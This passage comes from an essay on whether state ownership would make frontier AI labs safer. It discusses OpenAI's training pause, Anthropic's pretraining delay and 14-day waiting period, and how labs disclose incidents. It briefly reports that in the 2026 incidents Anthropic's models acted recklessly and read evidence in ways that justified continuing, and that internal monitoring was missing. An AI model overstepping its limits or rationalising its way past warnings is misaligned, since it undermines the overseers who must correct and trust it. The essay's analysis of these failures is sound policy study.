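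These failures partly fit the theory that private owners neglect precautions nobody pays for, since OpenAI protected the products its customers used better than its internal tests. Two AI researchers told Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, that labs have often not deployed safeguards internally, so the problem may be widespread. But neither company's account shows that anyone skipped monitoring to save money or beat a rival. The unheeded warning at OpenAI also resembles the warnings that failed to reach decision-makers at NASA and HealthCare.gov, so public ownership might not have prevented this failure.

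OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. It also moved staff to safety work, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. A company facing competition can therefore stop training voluntarily, but OpenAI did so only after an accident that another company had made public.

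### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The delay did not follow a particular accident. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

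Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week standstill would use up about half of it. But the company's other research continues during the delay, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that dangerous capabilities would be postponed by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

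If that estimate is right, the delay also shortened Anthropic's lead by much less than six weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected the delay to do little financial harm or welcomed the caution, though a single day's price change is weak evidence of either. The AI Futures Project's estimate doesn't measure the delay's whole benefit, because better security and 100 more people working on safety could reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

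Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later models. Lifland expects this to matter more than the pretraining delay. If Anthropic kept to the wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their result is not independent support.

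Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. The prisoner's dilemma roughly predicts this difference, since a legal requirement would also slow Anthropic's American rivals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of separate decisions to slow down.

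The two leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, are holding back models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). This costs them revenue, but a lab can still use an unreleased model for its own research, so it doesn't necessarily fall behind. Some employees told Mills they fear that executives will eventually choose profit over safety. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

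### Races to the top

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that competition can improve safety as well as damage it. Competing labs have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes their own lab seem more responsible. They also have a reason to make safer products, as long as customers want them and can tell which products are safer. Hadshar and Davidson don't know whether these benefits outweigh the pressure to cut corners, but they warn that a single project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice.

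The events of July 2026 give this argument some support. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the oldest had gone unnoticed since January. A single secret project would have had no other lab's mistakes to learn from. However, neither lab discovered the other's incidents, and the first announcement came from Hugging Face, the victim. A company attacked by a state laboratory could also make an announcement, unless the government persuaded it to keep quiet.

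Amodei says good practices also spread through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he says. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but worries that some candidates name a practice only because they want the job. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, and that doing so pushes them to go faster. Amodei accepts that leading the field speeds it up, but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy.

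### What labs choose to disclose

Most of this evidence comes from the labs themselves, and even an honest lab can misjudge its own incidents. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In September it withdrew that reading and said it now thought its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and said its pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

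OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days in total, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. But OpenAI limited the investigation to July 7 to 13, so it did not cover why the warning in late May had led to so little. Anthropic later gave METR broader terms, which included at least eight weeks, records from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. This could be an example of a race to the top, or Anthropic may have had more time to arrange it.

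The number of incidents a lab reports is a poor measure of its safety because it also depends on how many records the lab searches. Anthropic searched about 481 million. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

Outsiders also can't easily check a pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Evaluators working inside the company could answer that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei promised them lasting access similar to an employee's, and they had started work by November.

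Governments also choose what to disclose. The White House, for example, has not published its testing framework. No state laboratory is known to be at the frontier, so nobody can compare accident records under state and private ownership.

### What a state owner would change

| Pressure on today's labs | Likely effect of state ownership |
|---|---|
| Sales and share price | Removed, unless the government owned shares for the income |
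| Domestic rivals | Removed if the project merged the labs, though teams inside it might still compete |
| Foreign rivals | Kept, and perhaps strengthened |
| Lawsuits | Mostly removed, along with the caution they encourage |
| Reputation with customers and recruits | Weakened, especially in a secret project |
| Public objections from staff | Weakened if the work were classified |
| Elections, yearly budgets, district jobs and military orders | Added |

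Merging the labs would solve the prisoner's dilemma between American companies, because one owner could slow all of them. Hadshar and Davidson point out that regulation might achieve much of this without a merger. The dilemma with China would remain. Aschenbrenner hoped that a merged project would use part of its lead for safety, but the lead might not grow if China responded by centralizing its own AI development. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

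Losing public dissent could matter as much as losing rivals. More than a thousand employees signed the July statement in full view of their employers, and others spoke to reporters about models they considered unsafe. Staff at a classified laboratory could face prosecution for describing the same models to a journalist.
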